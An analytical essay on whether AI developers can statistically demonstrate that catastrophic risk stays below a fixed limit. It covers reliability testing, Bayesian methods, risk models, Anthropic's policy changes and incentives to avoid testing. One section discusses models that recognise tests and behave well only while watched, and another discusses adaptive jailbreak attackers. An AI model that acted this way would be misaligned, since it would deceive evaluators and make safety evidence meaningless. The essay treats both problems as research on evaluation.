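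Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with proposing a fixed maximum for the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they denied having proposed one. Demonstrable reliability depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and by 2011 cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible.

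An AI developer can run many copies of a model at once. If each trial takes a minute, 300 billion trials would take one copy 570,000 years but a million copies about seven months. Running that many trials would be extremely expensive but physically possible, which it was not for a flight-control computer in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini point out that with enough simulated trials, the main doubt shifts from the sample size to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a failure. For an AI model, that program might have to judge whether a long technical answer would help someone build a weapon. Overlooking one failure in a hundred would make little difference to the count, but if the program cannot recognise a novel kind of failure, all 300 billion trials provide no evidence about it.

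### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer usually knows something about a system before testing it, but seldom enough to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Analysts often choose a prior for mathematical convenience instead. Zhao and colleagues warn that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on unjustified details of that prior. Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a partial belief that an assessor can defend and uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

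Suppose the assessor is confident, with probability θ, that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε, which is stricter than the limit, δ. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly ε if the goal has been met and only just above δ if it hasn't, because a system barely over the limit is the hardest to catch. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the system meets the limit is at least

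θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − δ)ⁿ].

Suppose the limit is again 1 in 1,000 and the goal is 1 in 100,000. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system meets the goal needs 755 failure-free trials to reach 95% confidence that it meets the limit, a quarter of the 2,995 in the standard calculation. One who starts out 10% confident needs about 5,200. Counting prior confidence is therefore a good reply to the impossibility arguments when the required failure rate is moderate. But for 100 million uses, the same 90% confidence only reduces the number of trials needed from 300 billion to about 75 billion.

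The formula also shows how much the required number of trials depends on the prior belief. An assessor who is already 95% confident that the system meets the goal needs no trials. Much of the burden of proof therefore falls on the evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations, the records of similar systems and checks of simple backup systems, such as one that might bring a driverless car safely to a stop. General-purpose AI models have few components that simple, and no long record of similar systems that assessors first judged safe and then watched in service.

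Regulators might welcome two further consequences of conservative inference. First, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor's initial belief gives no basis for one. Second, failures count heavily. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles of driving to support a certain safety claim, compared with 5 billion under the standard method.

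### What driverless cars did instead

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the failure-free-trials formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would therefore have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. The report calculated that existing fleets might need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the distances required for various safety claims, and concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Using conservative inference, Zhao and colleagues found that an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, while one who was only 10% confident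 would need 476 million.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has driven almost exactly the RAND distance. By June 2026 it had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Those miles came from carrying paying passengers, so the evidence that would have been needed to justify releasing the cars came from releasing them. Waymo says it uses a separate safety case to decide when a vehicle is ready, and the road data to validate its performance afterward.

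The mileage doesn't by itself meet the RAND standard, which requires a distance free of deaths. Waymo's most severe published category combines deaths with serious injuries. Its cars had about 3 such crashes, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide firm evidence sooner. The results apply to the conditions in which the cars drove, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that these were all urban roads the company had mapped beforehand.

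Changes to the software weaken the evidence too. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to meet the target. If the assessor is 99% confident that a new version is at least as safe, the new version still needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor's strong initial confidence applied only to the old design. AI developers also update their models after release, and a trouble-free record for one version supports the next only as far as someone can justify confidence that the next is at least as safe.

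Researchers have since built gradual deployment into the method. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a small fleet operates first and expands as its safe record raises the conservative estimate of how long it will keep running without failure. Early risk stays small because few cars are on the road.

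An AI developer could copy the procedure for moderate harms by releasing a model to a few thousand users and watching for attempted fraud or hacking. The procedure works less well for catastrophes. A driverless car that fails usually hurts a few people, and the operator can recall the fleet. In the worked example, the first failure costs $1 trillion, so a small deployment limits how likely the disaster is but not how bad it would be. There may also be no lesser harm, like serious injuries in the case of cars, that is common enough to count and similar enough to the catastrophe to be informative.

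### Certifying a model against a stated limit

Levy and Perl offer the most complete proposal for turning a limit on AI failures into a pass-or-fail test. A public authority first sets the maximum failure rate, δ, and the conditions of use. The developer then estimates the system's failure rate from samples and adds a margin for statistical error. The system passes only if this upper bound is no higher than δ. Anyone can repeat the test against the same δ, and the developer must repeat it after any material update.

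The sampling method is meant to estimate how often a system fails without waiting for failures. The tester takes an image that the system classifies correctly, such as a pedestrian seen by an automatic braking system, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer. A score above a certain threshold counts as a failure. If the scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often they would exceed the threshold, even if none of the samples did. The tester then repeats this for many images, averages the results and uses a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to set the margin of error.

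This method works only if the scores follow a bell curve, even far out in the tail where there are no samples. Levy and Perl report that the estimates came within 1% of the exact answer for small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, in under 16 minutes rather than hours. For language models, the scores often fail the test for a bell curve when the alterations are typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The estimates in those experiments were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but an error that large exceeds the 0.1% limit and is more than a million times the one-in-a-billion limit that Levy and Perl adopt for their braking example.

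The margin for error is a further obstacle. Levy and Perl say that a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance, but do not give it for their own example. Hoeffding's inequality implies at least

n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²),

where α is the permitted chance of error. For a limit of one in a billion and 99% confidence, this comes to about 2.3 billion billion samples, compared with 4.6 billion failure-free trials under the simpler formula. The inequality is inefficient here because it makes no use of the fact that failures are rare. For a limit of 0.1% it would take 2.3 million samples, which is feasible for an automated test.

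Levy and Perl acknowledge most of these weaknesses and present the braking system as a proof of concept, not a certification of a real product. They note that random sampling may also miss a narrow range of inputs on which the system fails badly, so an unsafe system may be certified. For catastrophic risk from general-purpose models, the second stage would need a different kind of evidence.

### Risk models and expert estimates

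A risk model can substitute for direct trials. It divides the path to a catastrophe into steps and multiplies their estimated probabilities. Some steps happen often enough for their probabilities to be measured, and experts estimate the rest. In a 2025 pilot study by SaferAI, a French non-profit, experts used results from a benchmark of hacking tasks to estimate probabilities for a risk model.

Whether such a model can show that a limit is met depends on the standard of proof. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and the experts' best estimates for the five steps of a biological attack multiply to 0.01%. Each estimate has a 5% chance of being too low by more than a factor of three. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the upper 95% bound on the product is about 12 times the best estimate, or 0.12%. Averaging over the uncertainty gives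 an updated probability of about 0.03%. The risk is therefore within the limit if the limit applies to the updated probability, but not if it applies to the upper bound.

Assuming the experts' errors are independent is again optimistic. If the experts share a mistaken view of how useful AI is to an attacker, they may underestimate every step. Underestimating each of five steps by a factor of three would make the overall estimate 243 times too low, putting the actual risk at 2.4%. Nobody can check the experts' record on AI catastrophes to find out how likely such a shared error is.

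Even engineers with much better data have trouble showing that a limit is met. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that the expensive analyses regulators rely on to authorise a system are often wrong about how improbable accidents are, and does not blame bad intent. A risk model is still useful for finding the step where a safeguard would help most, because that depends more on comparisons between steps than on the final figure. But the model is only as good as its least reliable estimate when it is used to prove that a risk is below 0.1%.

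### Capability thresholds as a stand-in

Capability thresholds don't require estimating tiny probabilities. They depend on whether the model can do something dangerous, which ordinary testing can often determine. If a model fails all 59 independent attempts at a task, the failure-free-trials formula, applied to successes instead of failures, gives 95% confidence that its success rate is below 5%.

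That result is informative and easy to get, but it falls far short of showing that a limit on catastrophic risk has been met. An attacker who can try 100 times with a 5% chance each time will almost certainly succeed at least once. The attacker may also have better tools, more patience or more expertise than the evaluator. Evaluators therefore still need a risk model to connect the result to a limit.

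The stand-in is most convincing when the model is far below the threshold. If the model cannot complete even the easy parts of a dangerous task, the added risk is small under almost any plausible estimate of the number of attackers. Near the threshold, the conclusion depends on the estimate of attackers. Once the model has crossed the threshold, a capability test no longer gives any reason to think the risk is acceptable, so the developer has to show that its safeguards work.

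### What a safety case can establish

A safety case combines all these kinds of evidence in one argument. A developer might argue that its model gives little help with weapons, that filters block most of the help it could give, and that monitoring would catch users who got past the filters. Reviewers can then challenge each claim and the evidence for it.

Every such argument depends on assumptions, such as that the testers found the model's full abilities. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a cautious way to include them, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever an assumption is false. The probability of catastrophe is then at most

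P(catastrophe if the assumptions hold) + P(an assumption is false).

To meet a 0.1% limit in this way, the developer has to be at least 99.9% sure that all its assumptions are true together, even if the rest of the argument is perfect. It can be less sure if it shows that a false assumption would rarely lead to disaster. If only one in 100 false assumptions would, being 90% sure is enough. Independent layers of protection therefore strengthen a safety case more than a more detailed analysis of one layer does. British nuclear guidance followed similar logic. It never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000, so designers had to add separate protection.

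Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, goes further and doubts that a numerical target is meaningful for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals and behaviour compatible with human values. Alignment lacks the accident statistics, well-defined failures and consistent system behaviour over time that aviation has. The range of possible inputs is also effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish an overall failure probability. Navaie would instead ask for stronger evidence where a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse. This is sensible advice for researchers, but a regulator can't use it to decide when a safety case is good enough, and a limit was attractive mainly because it would settle that.

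Independent checking could make safety cases more credible, but it seems to be rare. In a pilot review of 10 alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team study of its main claim. The sample was small, so the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%, and one person classified all the papers.

Good practice can produce safe systems even when nobody can prove in advance that they are safe. Levy and Perl repeat a finding from 2011 that no commercial aircraft had crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, aviation's main standard for how engineers develop and check code. The record depends partly on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software followed its specification, but the specification was dangerous. The record also took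 decades of flying to accumulate, with investigators examining each accident, so regulators could not have had this evidence when they first adopted the standard.

### When models recognise tests

All the calculations so far assume that a model behaves in tests as it will in use. An AI model, unlike a braking system, may break this assumption by recognising the test and behaving well only while it lasts. Navaie notes that an apparent pass may then be evidence of deception.

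A developer that knows how often a model recognises tests can adjust the trial count accordingly. If the model recognises 90% of tests and never fails those, only about 300 of 2,995 trials are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no bound.

Suppose that, in the worked example, a certain share of unsafe models recognise every test and always pass. The other unsafe models still pass each round 20% of the time, and safe models 90% of the time.

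| Passes in a row | Probability unsafe if no unsafe models recognise tests | If 10% do | If 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.025% | 0.084% | 0.14% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 0.074% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 0.0003% | 0.085% | 0.17% |
| 7 | Below 0.0001% | 0.105% | 0.21% |

If 10% of unsafe models recognise tests, the developer can still meet the 0.1% limit after two passes. A third pass lowers the risk very little, and each pass from the fourth onwards raises it. This is because a safe model has a 10% chance of triggering a false alarm in each round, while an unsafe model that recognises the tests never triggers an alarm, so a long perfect record starts to suggest the unsafe model. After seven passes the risk is above the limit again. If 20% of unsafe models recognise tests, no number of passes is enough to meet the limit.

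The developer would do better to spend its money on a different kind of test, such as examining the model's internal workings or running tests that are harder to tell from real use. The share of unsafe models that recognise tests is a guess, and in this example the difference between 10% and 20% determines whether the limit can ever be met.

### When attackers adapt

Attackers create another problem for the formula, which treats each use as a random draw, because they search for inputs that make the safeguards fail. Small changes may be enough. Levy and Perl cite work in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request switched leading language models between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. A skilled person may take a week to find a weakness that random testing would hit once in 100 billion tries, and can then use it every time and publish it for others.

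Evaluators can partly allow for this by sampling attackers instead of inputs. If 59 skilled red teams each spend a week on the model and none succeeds, the developer has 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar teams would succeed in a week. Lowering that 5% to 0.1% would require 2,995 teams. Even then, the result would apply only to teams with the same skills, tools and time. After release, attackers can keep working and use methods that did not exist during testing.

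## Can a fixed limit give developers reasons to avoid testing?

So far, the developer's only reason to avoid a test has been its cost, but an acceptable-risk limit can create another. If a model's estimated risk is just below the limit, the developer is already allowed to release it, and another test could take that permission away. Free information never hurts on average when people can respond to it as they like, but under a limit, some results would bar the developer from releasing the model. Operations researchers found this problem in the 1970s and argued for more than a decade about what it meant.

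### Blau's dilemma

In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974), Blau gave an example of a chance-constrained plan in which information had a negative value, and perfect information was worth even less than a sample. In symbols,

0 > EVSI > EVPI,

where EVSI is the expected value of sample information, such as an imperfect test, and EVPI is the expected value of perfect information. In ordinary decision theory, EVPI is at least as large as EVSI, and neither is ever below zero.

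A made-up version of the heating-oil problem shows the same pattern. Suppose a company's policy requires at least a 95% chance of meeting demand. Demand is 100 units in 96% of winters and 200 units in the other 4%, the severe ones, and each unit in stock costs $1. Without a forecast, the company satisfies the policy by stocking 100 units, which meets demand 96% of the time. With a perfect forecast, it knows when a severe winter is coming and has to stock 200 units for it, because 100 would certainly be too few.

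| Forecast | Average cost | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | – |
| Predicts half of severe winters, no false alarms | $102 | −$2 |
| Perfect | $104 | −$4 |

The forecasts look harmful only because the company's costs leave out the damage from shortages. The perfect forecast prevents a shortage in 4% of winters, so it pays for itself if each shortage does more than $100 of damage. The 95% policy was supposed to account for that damage, but the planner minimises only the cost of oil.

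Charnes and Cooper, who had invented the method, complained in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* that Blau had gone from one basic model to a range of philosophical objections without developing them. The argument resumed after Hogan, Morris and Thompson published a critical article in 1981. In *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, Charnes and Cooper (1983) dismissed the article's example as artificial and its analysis as wrong.

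Jagannathan then tried to bring the two approaches together. *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (Jagannathan, 1985) derives the value of a sample for a planner who updates by Bayes' theorem, and extends the results to chance constraints. In this version, information did not have negative value. LaValle objected in a 1987 response that it relied on a utility function, which changed the problem, so Blau's example still stood. Jagannathan, in *Response*, offered a counterexample and said that LaValle's claim rested on a misstated result. Nau re-examined the exchange in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

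LaValle's objection is the most relevant one for AI. A planner can ensure that information never has negative expected value by assigning a loss to failure and minimising the total expected loss, but this replaces the fixed limit with the expected-loss rule.

Another solution is to apply the limit to the whole plan instead of to each decision. The oil company could then ignore a perfect forecast, stock 100 units every winter and still meet demand 96% of the time. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) identifies the same condition for a cautious decision-maker who judges plans by their worst plausible expected value. Free information can be bad for this person if they have to act on it, but not if they can choose a plan that ignores it.

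An AI regulator would probably find it hard to accept a limit on the risk of a developer's whole plan. Suppose a model in the worked example starts with a 0.08% probability of being unsafe, and a flag raises it to 0.64%. The developer could release the model anyway, because the plan's risk was only 0.08% when the developer made it. A limit on the whole plan is also weaker. If the model starts at 0.5%, a plan to release it after one pass has a 0.5% × 20% = 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the plan would meet the limit with one pass instead of two.

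### Rules that depend on belief

Pozzi and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing rules about the true state of the world from rules about what somebody believes. A ban on releasing unsafe models is a rule about the true state, so a developer can include it in an ordinary expected-loss calculation by treating the loss from releasing an unsafe model as infinite. Free information still cannot make the developer worse off. A limit is a rule about belief, and no adjustment to the losses can reproduce it, because the same model can go from legal to illegal to release when the estimate of its risk changes.

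They write about maintaining buildings and other structures, and suggest imagining police officers who keep a building closed whenever its estimated chance of failure is above a threshold. An inspection then gives the owner information, but the result may also lead the police to close the building. Ignoring the result would not return the owner to the position they were in before the inspection.

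The proof that free information cannot hurt relied on the value of the decision being a convex function of p, the probability that the model is unsafe. With a 0.1% limit, the value in billions of dollars becomes

V(p) = 10 − 1,000p if p is at most 0.1%, and 0 if p is higher.

At the limit, the value drops from $9 billion to zero. The value is then no longer a convex function of the developer's belief, so a test that would replace that belief with one of two others can lower the expected value.

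The developer would choose to release any model with a risk between 0.1% and the 1% break-even probability, but the limit forbids this. If a model's estimated risk is below that range, the developer has reason to avoid a test that might move the estimate into it. If the estimate is already inside the range, the developer will pay a great deal for a test that might move it out. Pozzi and colleagues call these effects information avoidance and overvaluation.

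### Both effects in the worked example

If the probability that a model is unsafe starts at 0.08%, the limit permits release, which is worth $9.2 billion. Suppose the developer can run a free round of testing. The model passes 89.9% of the time, in which case the probability that it is unsafe falls to 0.02%. Otherwise the test flags the model, the probability rises to 0.64%, and the limit forbids release. The test prevents the release of an unsafe model 0.064% of the time, which saves $0.63 billion on average. But it also blocks a safe model 9.99% of the time, which loses $1.00 billion on average. The free test is worth minus $0.37 billion, and the developer would pay up to that amount to avoid it. Under the expected-loss rule, the test would be worth zero, because the developer would release the model after either result.

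Whether avoiding the test is bad for society depends on why the limit is 0.1%. If the catastrophe costs $1 trillion, the test does harm because it leads to the withdrawal of a model that is still worth releasing. But a 0.1% limit on a model with a $10 billion benefit implies that the catastrophe costs $10 trillion. If that figure is right, the same test is worth $5.4 billion to society, and the developer still wants to avoid it.

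The limit has the opposite effect when the estimate is 0.11%, as it is for the developer in the original example after one pass. The developer cannot release the model under the limit, so the model is worth nothing to it unless another test changes the estimate. Because a second pass would allow release, another round of testing is worth $8.8 billion to the developer under the limit, but nothing under the expected-loss rule.

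A test that provides almost no information can still be valuable to a developer when a model is near the limit. For example, a test might flag 12% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If a model has a 0.101% probability of being unsafe, a pass lowers that to 0.099%, which is just enough to meet the limit. Taking the test is then worth $8.1 billion to the developer. For a model that starts at 0.099%, the same test is worth minus $0.9 billion.

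Pozzi and colleagues get similar results for a damaged structure. An owner who would lose three times the repair cost if it failed would choose to repair it only if the chance of failure were above a third. Society puts the loss at ten times the repair cost and requires a repair when the chance of failure is above 10%. The owner would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to prevent an inspection when that chance is just below 10%, and up to 56% to get one when it is just above.

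One important exception to the avoidance result is when a developer can overturn a flag, which the calculation treats as final. If the developer can retest for $1 billion a round and release after two further passes, the free test at 0.08% is worth about $0.23 billion instead of minus $0.37 billion. Avoidance is therefore a bigger problem when a bad result is hard to overturn, either because the same errors recur or because the company has publicly declared its model dangerous.

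The other exception is a sufficiently accurate test. When the probability that the model is unsafe is 0.08%, a perfect test would be worth $0.79 billion, because this developer bears the full harm and wouldn't want to release a model it knew to be unsafe. The oil company was worse off with a perfect forecast because it did not pay for shortages. If the round still detects 80% of unsafe models, the developer no longer has a reason to avoid it once the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to about 6.3%. A flag then raises the probability that the model is unsafe to 1%, where the developer would choose to withhold it even without the limit. More accurate tests can therefore also make developers more willing to run them.

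*Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) shows how both effects can arise when an owner makes decisions repeatedly over many years. The paper assumes that the owner must share everything it learns with the regulator. A developer that can keep its results private has the easier option of testing as often as it likes and reporting only the passes. An unsafe model that passes 20% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five rounds and an 89% chance in ten.

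### Anthropic's experience

The best evidence that this happens in AI comes from Anthropic. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, used what the company's announcement of version 3 calls "if-then" commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a capability threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, adds that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place. The policy set no limit on the probability of catastrophe, but what the company had to do still depended on what it believed about a model. An earlier version of the policy let the company keep its existing safeguards if it judged a model sufficiently far from the next threshold.

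In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, cited the old policy's incentives as one reason. The next thresholds were widely understood to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would reach these thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development or slowing it to a similar degree. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company and, in his view, would have done the public little good. He described enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements.

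An earlier threshold had worked better. It required strong protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) by people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. This was difficult but achievable, and Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many departments to work on it together. He concluded that such commitments work best when the target is ambitious but within reach.

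The worked example suggests why. Suppose that after a flag, a developer can add a safeguard that costs $1 billion and prevents 90% of catastrophes. The safeguard lowers the risk after a flag from 0.64% to 0.06%, which is within the limit, so the developer can still release the model. The free test at 0.08% is now worth $0.48 billion instead of minus $0.37 billion, because the developer can respond to a flag by adding the safeguard.

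Karnofsky's account is good evidence of the incentive but weaker evidence of its effects. It describes pressure on how Anthropic interpreted its results, but mentions no test that the company refused to run. He was also defending a decision to drop the commitment, and his case was stronger the more the old policy had distorted judgements. At least once, Anthropic chose caution when it was unsure. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

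Critics mostly accepted that the old policy was unworkable, but they did not think this excused Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thought it better to abandon the commitments openly than to break them quietly later. But he argued that people had relied on the commitments, that Anthropic employees had encouraged them to, and that the company would now release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that Anthropic should never have published the old policy and should be held accountable for breaking its promises.

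Williams and Freund considered whether Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause and relied on the escape clause, which allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They thought this would give Anthropic a different perverse incentive, to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. They preferred an honest change of policy, but warned that the change made the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely.

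It is easier for a developer to be honest about a bad finding when there is no penalty for it. Anthropic now publishes risk reports and safety roadmaps, and Karnofsky expects the reports to be franker because no automatic pause depends on them. But a finding that cannot change the decision has no value to the decision-maker. If Anthropic would release its model whatever the report concluded, the new policy has removed its reason to avoid bad news but left it with no reason to look for any. The reports would then be useful mainly to outsiders, such as regulators and customers, who can act on them.

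### Remedies

A regulator could make the tests compulsory. Pozzi and colleagues note that building codes can already require owners to collect data. They also consider a stronger rule, under which the regulator would specify how to calculate the value of information to society and force owners to buy any information that cost less than its calculated value. They expect this rule to be controversial.

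Compulsory testing does not ensure that the developer tries hard to find problems. With a model at 0.08%, the developer expects to lose $0.37 billion from an ordinary round of testing and nothing from a test that never flags anything, so it would rather run the second. The regulator would therefore have to specify how good the test must be, including how much time, expertise and access the testers get.

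A regulator could also treat every untested model as above the limit. If it assigned each new frontier model a starting probability of 0.5%, a developer would need evidence before releasing it and so could not benefit from ignorance. This would largely solve avoidance, but it would make overvaluation more common, and developers would look for the test that was easiest to pass.

For example, a developer with a model at 0.11% might choose between the ordinary round and a weaker test, which detects only 15% of unsafe models but never flags a safe one. Passing either test would bring the probability below 0.1%. The table shows what each test is worth before its cost is subtracted, counting the catastrophe as a $10 trillion loss to society.

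| Test | Value to the developer | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary round (detects 80%, flags 10% of safe models) | $8.8 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Weak test (detects 15%, flags no safe models) | $9.1 billion | $0.5 billion |

The developer prefers the weak test, but society would much prefer the ordinary one. The regulator therefore needs to choose the tests even when developers are eager to test.

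Outside evaluators could help if they choose the tests and report every result directly to the regulator. An evaluator that the developer hires, and can decline to hire again, shares some of the developer's incentives. Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic's new policy for relying largely on the company's own reports and guaranteeing independent review only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations exist to do more. Williams and Freund reply that committing to work with such organisations would help create them. That seems right, but the commitment alone would not make the organisations independent of their client.

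Pozzi and colleagues concentrate on a more fundamental remedy, changing what the owner (here, the developer) stands to lose. If a failure costs society more than it costs the owner, the regulator can charge the owner the difference. The owner's preferred decision then matches society's, the limit becomes redundant, and free information can no longer hurt. In their example, the regulator fines the owner about four times the repair cost for a failure and pays 30% of the cost of repairs. They chose these figures so that penalties would cover the subsidies on average. Under this scheme, the owner values information at 70% of its value to society, and the regulator could close the gap by subsidising inspections.

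A penalty after an AI catastrophe would not work. If the developer counts a harm of $1 trillion and society counts $10 trillion, the penalty would have to be $9 trillion, which no company could pay. The regulator could instead charge for the risk in advance, as Pozzi and colleagues also suggest. If the risk is 0.08%, the charge would be 0.08% × $9 trillion = $7.2 billion. Passing a test would reduce the charge to $1.6 billion, and the developer would value the test at $5.4 billion, as society does.

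A charge like this removes the sudden drop at the limit, so a tiny change in the estimate no longer has such a large effect. But the developer would still save $0.9 billion for each reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the estimate, so the regulator would need an estimate that the developer did not control. A charge also depends more on exact numbers than a limit does, because the regulator has to know how large each model's risk is, not just which side of 0.1% it is on.

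### When the developer bears little of the harm

An expected-loss rule can have a similar fault if the developer applies it only to its own losses. Suppose the developer receives the whole $10 billion benefit but would bear only $100 billion of the $1 trillion harm, because it would go bankrupt at that point. Its private break-even probability is then 10% instead of 1%. The next table shows the value of a single free round to the developer under each rule, if the result is final.

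| Starting probability | Expected-loss rule, developer bears all the harm | Expected-loss rule, developer bears a tenth | Limit, developer bears all the harm | Limit, developer bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | $0 | $0 | −$0.37 billion | −$0.94 billion |
| 0.11% | $0 | $0 | $8.8 billion | $9.0 billion |
| 0.5% | $2.97 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A developer that bears a tenth of the harm and follows its own expected-loss rule has no reason to avoid free information, but it would gain nothing from this test. A flag would raise the probability from 0.5% to 3.86%, still far below the developer's 10% threshold, so it would release the model regardless of the result. Even a perfect test would be worth only $0.45 billion to this developer, compared with $4.95 billion if it bore all the harm. Since a round of testing costs $1 billion, it would never test.

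The limit does better in that case. A single round of testing at 0.5% is worth nothing because one pass is not enough to allow release, but two passes are. A plan to run up to two rounds and release after two passes is worth about $6.1 billion to the developer after testing costs. A limit can therefore lead a developer to test when it otherwise would not. Below the limit, however, a developer that bears less of the harm has more reason to avoid testing, because it gains less from catching an unsafe model and loses just as much from a false alarm.

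Even when no limit applies, developers may avoid information that other people would react to. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of negligence (failing to take reasonable care) and recklessness (knowingly exposing others to a risk). The law usually punishes recklessness more severely, so a company may be safer in court if it never learned of the risk. They also cite an environmental clean-up project that took few field samples, to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success.

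Developers could still have a reason to avoid testing if a regulator applied the expected-loss rule. If the regulator valued the harm at $10 trillion, its break-even probability for this model would be the same as the 0.1% limit, and a developer that estimated the risk at 0.08% would have the same reason to avoid the test. The incentive arises when one party decides whether to test, another decides what happens as a result, and the two disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

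## What happens to each rule when the risk cannot be estimated?

The worked example assumes a single probability that the model is unsafe (0.5%) and a single level of harm ($1 trillion). Developers and regulators rarely have either figure for a real model. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, points out that cost-benefit analysis works when analysts can quantify the probability of harm with reasonable confidence. They often can't do this for an unprecedented catastrophe, such as runaway AI, but leaving the catastrophe out could seriously skew the analysis.

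Three problems can arise when estimating a risk, and each affects the two rules differently. Experts may be able to place the probability only within a wide range, the harm may have no clear upper bound, or the catastrophe may be one that nobody has thought of.

### A probability somewhere between 0.01% and 2%

Suppose experts agree only that the model has between a 0.01% and a 2% chance of being unsafe. That range includes both the 0.1% limit and the 1% break-even probability. Releasing the model would gain $9.9 billion on average at the bottom of the range and lose $10 billion on average at the top.

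The expected-loss rule needs a single probability, so the developer might average over the experts' range, but the result depends on how it weights the values. If every value is equally likely, the average is 1.005%, just above break-even, and the rule forbids release. But experts often think about small probabilities in factors of ten. If the true value is as likely to lie between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%, the average is 0.38% and the rule permits release. The experts' range gives no reason to prefer either weighting.

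Other rules avoid the weighting. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) proposes one. The decision-maker calculates the expected value of each action under every plausible probability, then picks the action whose lowest expected value is highest. Releasing could have an expected value as low as minus $10 billion and withholding is worth zero, so the developer withholds. Plain maximin is stricter because it compares actions only by their worst outcomes. It would forbid release whenever the probability of the $1 trillion catastrophe is above zero.

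Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, instead compares actions by their regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best one available. If the probability is really 2%, releasing costs $10 billion more than withholding. If it is really 0.01%, withholding gives up $9.9 billion. The developer picks the action with the smaller maximum regret, so it withholds, by a margin of $100 million.

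| Rule | What it compares | Decision | Highest top of the range that allows release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, all values equally likely | Average of 1.005% with 1% | Withhold | 1.99% |
| Expected loss, equal weight per factor of ten | Average of 0.38% with 1% | Release | About 6.5% |
| Worst-case expected utility | −$10 billion with $0 | Withhold | 1% |
| Minimax regret | $10 billion with $9.9 billion | Withhold | 1.99% |
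| Limit applied to the top of the range | 2% with 0.1% | Withhold | 0.1% |

The last column keeps the bottom of the range at 0.01%. It shows that worst-case expected utility is the expected-loss rule applied to the top of the range, at least when withholding is harmless. If withholding would let a rival take the market, and the rival's model might have a 3% chance of causing the same catastrophe, the worst case for withholding would be an expected loss of $30 billion, and the worst-case rule would favour release.

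A limit has to specify which number in the range counts, because it is the strictest rule in the table when applied to the highest number but would permit release when applied to the lowest.

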